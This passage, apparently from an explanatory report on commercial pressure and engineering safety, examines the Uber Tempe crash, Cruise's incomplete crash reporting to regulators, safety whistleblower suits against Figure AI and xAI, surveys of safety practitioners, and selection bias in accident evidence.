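Every time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they regularly met people crossing this way.

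Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake violently for obstacles that weren't there. The operator was supposed to act during that second if the danger was real, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, the software would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. The Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so by the formula used for the warehouse robot, it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, plus the distance it would travel before the brakes took hold. Immediate full braking would probably have made the impact much slower.

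But Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s². It could also increase the braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. Even without the delay, these limits would have left the impact speed above 30 mph.

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's. Simulations by Volvo suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed the frequency of its radar and was running both systems together. The NTSB did not investigate whether cost or haste had kept Uber from doing this earlier.

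Uber's staffing of the cars is clearer evidence of commercial pressure. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made recording easier. It told the NTSB that the staffing change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

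Uber's software still needed regular correction when the company removed the second person from its test cars, whereas Hendrycks expects companies to drop human checks that find nothing to correct. *The New York Times* reported days after the crash that the cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions and that the division was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. Robbie Miller, an Uber operations manager, had emailed executives five days before the crash to say that collisions were damaging a test car almost every other day.

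The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Its statement of probable cause does not mention cost or schedule. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also expected to manage safety, but had no experience doing so.

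Hardly any outside rules required Uber to do better. The federal vehicle standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke none of them by switching off Volvo's system. Arizona did not ask companies to submit a safety statement if the test car had someone inside. The federal government invited companies to publish a safety assessment, but by late 2019 only 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test self-driving cars in California. Uber published its first assessment more than seven months after the crash.

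Uber had its own rules, including a ban on phones, but enforced them poorly. In the period of about ten months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the ban and dismissed nine. Supervisors seldom watched footage from the in-car cameras unless someone had reported a problem. Regular checks might have caught the operator in Tempe, though nobody knows whether she had watched videos on earlier trips.

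Uber stopped testing immediately after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the speed to 25 mph. It also removed the braking delay and hired safety managers, some with experience in aviation. A local prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

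### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, broke a reporting rule after one of its driverless taxis injured a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

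Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a safe state after a minor collision. As with a humanoid robot that loses power, the designers' standard response became dangerous in circumstances the software didn't recognise. No investigator attributed this design to cost, and the evidence of commercial pressure concerns the company's actions afterwards.

A federal order required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, but Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings with federal and state officials the day after the crash, Cruise employees tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. Connection problems may have prevented some officials from seeing the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for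 misrepresenting safety information.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. They also found that executives were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise's car for the original collision. The company had a lot to lose, since California had allowed it to run a paid service around the clock in San Francisco less than two months before the collision.

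The law firm found no evidence that Cruise had tried to mislead the regulators. But in a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion and probably deserves more weight, because Cruise chose and paid the firm, though companies sometimes accept a settlement to avoid a trial.

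Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000, a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a smaller penalty to California. These sums were trivial for a company in which General Motors had invested many billions. Losing its permits did far more damage because Cruise had to stop its main business. Regulators could take the permits away because California required permission in advance. Under federal self-certification, regulators would first have had to establish a defect or a violation.

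### Robert Gruendel's suit against Figure AI

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company over his dismissal. He says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says he prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors, and that the company "gutted" it the same month a large investment round closed. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Figure AI attributes the dismissal to poor performance and calls his allegations false.

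Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports Gruendel's claim that Figure AI rejected several of his safety proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. He says the company fired him days after his most direct written complaints, and investors valued it at $39 billion that September. The timing is consistent with his account, but also with a dismissal for poor performance. No court appears to have ruled on the claims by late 2026, and nobody has reported a settlement.

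Even if Gruendel is right about the robot's strength, that alone would not show that Figure AI broke a norm. Many factory robots can kill a person, and their owners protect people with fences, speed limits and sensors. It matters more whether the company planned to let the robot work near people without such protection. The standard for balancing robots is unfinished, so much of the dispute may concern conduct that no specific standard covers. Gruendel's original safety plan, the revised version and the results of force tests would be more informative than either side's statements. A verdict might not show whether the robot was safe enough, because a jury could decide only why the company dismissed him.

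Companies that make only software have faced similar suits. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleged that the company had fired him for trying to add safeguards to its chatbot Grok, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. His claims are also untested, and they do not involve machinery.

### What safety staff report about cost and pressure

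Surveys can include people whose projects never had an accident. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) reports answers from 124 people who work on safety-critical systems, 93 of whom completed the questionnaire. The respondents worked in industries such as cars, aerospace, railways and process plants, many of them in Germany, Britain or the United States.

Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked how often economic factors strongly influence the way people handle hazards. Of the 93 who answered, 36 percent said often, 48 percent said rarely or occasionally, and 9 percent saw no such influence. The researchers conclude that safety is not typically a question of costs and benefits.

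That conclusion seems too reassuring. More than a third of respondents often saw a strong economic influence, and a company that gives in to pressure even once may cause an accident. The survey also combined "rarely" and "occasionally" in a single answer, though the difference matters a great deal here. But an economic influence isn't necessarily improper. An engineer who picks the cheaper of two equally safe valves could truthfully report an economic influence, and safety standards allow companies to consider whether a further reduction in risk is practicable.

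Some participants described pressure more directly in written comments. Twenty-four described a workplace culture that misunderstood, undervalued or failed to support safety work, and 20 described a supportive one. One respondent said a safety requirement could not override an ordinary functional requirement. Another called safety "a check box activity at best" at two former employers, but said other employers had considered it from the start of the design.

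Another question was how well standards and methods ensure safety in several industries, including some with highly automated systems. Of the 102 people who responded, between 22 and 36 said they did not know, depending on the industry. In every industry, at least half of those with an opinion thought the standards and methods were only slightly adequate or not adequate at all. Traffic control and medicine received the best ratings. This suggests that engineers who want to follow safety norms may lack usable ones for highly automated machines.

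The sample limits what these percentages can show. Gleirscher and Nyokabi advertised the survey in professional groups on LinkedIn, on mailing lists and elsewhere, and invited more than 20 people personally. They estimate that between 0.1 and 5 percent of each group's members replied. People frustrated by their managers might have been especially likely to answer, or companies with good safety cultures might have encouraged staff to take part. The survey also dates from 2017, before companies began selling humanoid robots controlled by large neural networks.

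In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. When the research organisation MITRE assessed safety culture for the FAA in 2020, many FAA staff said that senior leaders cared too much about the business interests of the companies the agency regulated.

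These surveys cover people directly responsible for certification, so they are better evidence about delegation than a general survey of engineers. However, many of the employees who felt pressure may have resisted it. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reorganised certification work to protect these employees, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay decisions.

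No comparable survey has asked engineers who build robots or AI controllers how often deadlines override safety work. The closest evidence comes from the small interview studies on hazard analysis, in which some practitioners said organisations avoid looking for hazards so that nobody can blame them for having known. Doing so would not break a norm that applies only to known hazards.

### Commercial reasons to comply

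Bypassing safety norms can be very expensive. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, mentions billions of dollars in losses for Boeing. Later estimates put the direct cost above $20 billion, over 130 times the $150 million at stake in Southwest's original order. In hindsight, simulator training was the better choice, even for a company that cared only about money.

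But managers have to decide before they know whether there will be an accident. If a shortcut saves S and an accident would cost L, a manager who considers only money will take the shortcut when they think the probability of an accident is below S/L. With savings of $150 million and a loss of $20 billion, that threshold is 0.75 percent. The real threshold was higher, because other airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training. A manager who mistakenly believes that pilots will respond in four seconds may estimate a probability far below the threshold and take the shortcut despite the huge potential loss.

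Small companies have even less to fear from liability. A start-up worth $100 million can't pay $1 billion in damages, so its owners don't bear the full cost of a disaster. An executive who approves a shortcut may also have left by the time anyone is hurt. Insurance can partly correct this if the insurer examines the risk beforehand. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover dangerous ones. An insurer could ask for an independent test before covering a robot that works near people. But insurers set premiums largely from past claims, and there are very few of these for new kinds of learned controller.

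Customers can also demand better safety. A carmaker that requires its suppliers to follow ISO 26262 gives them a commercial reason to comply, whether or not the law requires it. But customers can also push against safety. Southwest wanted to avoid the cost of simulator training, and Boeing gave it a contract that rewarded Boeing for minimizing training. Customers demand safety most effectively when they can judge it and would be harmed by its absence. Southwest could easily calculate the cost of simulator training but had no way to know how dangerous MCAS was.

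The end of Uber's and Cruise's self-driving programmes is weaker evidence than it seems that unsafe companies lose commercially, because both decisions had other causes. Uber was trying to reduce its losses during the pandemic when it sold its self-driving division to Aurora in December 2020, and it invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. The accidents probably made both programmes harder to rescue, but the companies might have given them up anyway.

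Uber tried to regain public trust before the sale. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, reports that in August 2020 the company promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars. The prospect of losing public permission to operate clearly influenced Uber, since its reforms were extensive and cost money, but it made them after the crash had killed someone.

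### What a list of accidents leaves out

A list of accidents can make commercial pressure look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 engineering projects have tight deadlines and the other 100 don't, and 1 percent of each group leads to an accident. On average, nine accidents will occur in projects with tight deadlines and one in the others. Investigators will find tight deadlines in 90 percent of the accidents, even though the deadlines made no difference. Learning whether pressure matters requires comparing accident rates in projects with and without it, which requires information about the projects that went well.

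Investigators also know that a crash followed, so an email about costs looks like a warning sign to them, though thousands of similar emails may have led only to a cheaper part. This is less of a problem with Boeing, where the documents directly connect training costs to how the company described MCAS. With Uber, the larger test fleet is clearly connected to the missing second operator, but the evidence that haste shaped the braking software is much weaker.

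The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because many violations never cause an accident. If the woman in Tempe had crossed a minute later, the public might never have learned that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and investigators would have had no reason to examine the company's lack of a safety plan. Lawsuits like Gruendel's reveal some hidden disputes, but only when an employee is willing to risk a career and pay a lawyer.

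Audits give a better idea of how common violations are, especially if inspectors choose what to examine without waiting for an accident. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA examined how Boeing built the aircraft, and the company reportedly failed 33 of 89 audits. An accident prompted this check too, but the results include the audits Boeing passed. The results don't show whether employees cut corners to save money or made mistakes.

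A few researchers have compared companies under different amounts of financial pressure. In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose studied American airlines over several decades and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. In 2017 Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that workplace injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at American companies that only just met or beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them easily. A likely explanation is that managers close to the target increased workloads or cut safety spending to reach it.

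Both studies include companies that had no serious accident, so they avoid the most serious selection bias. They suggest that financial pressure reduces safety, though other differences between the companies may explain part of the result. Neither study covers engineers who design controllers. The increase of 5 to 15 percent is much smaller than the Boeing case alone might suggest, and it could occur even if most companies under pressure still followed the rules.
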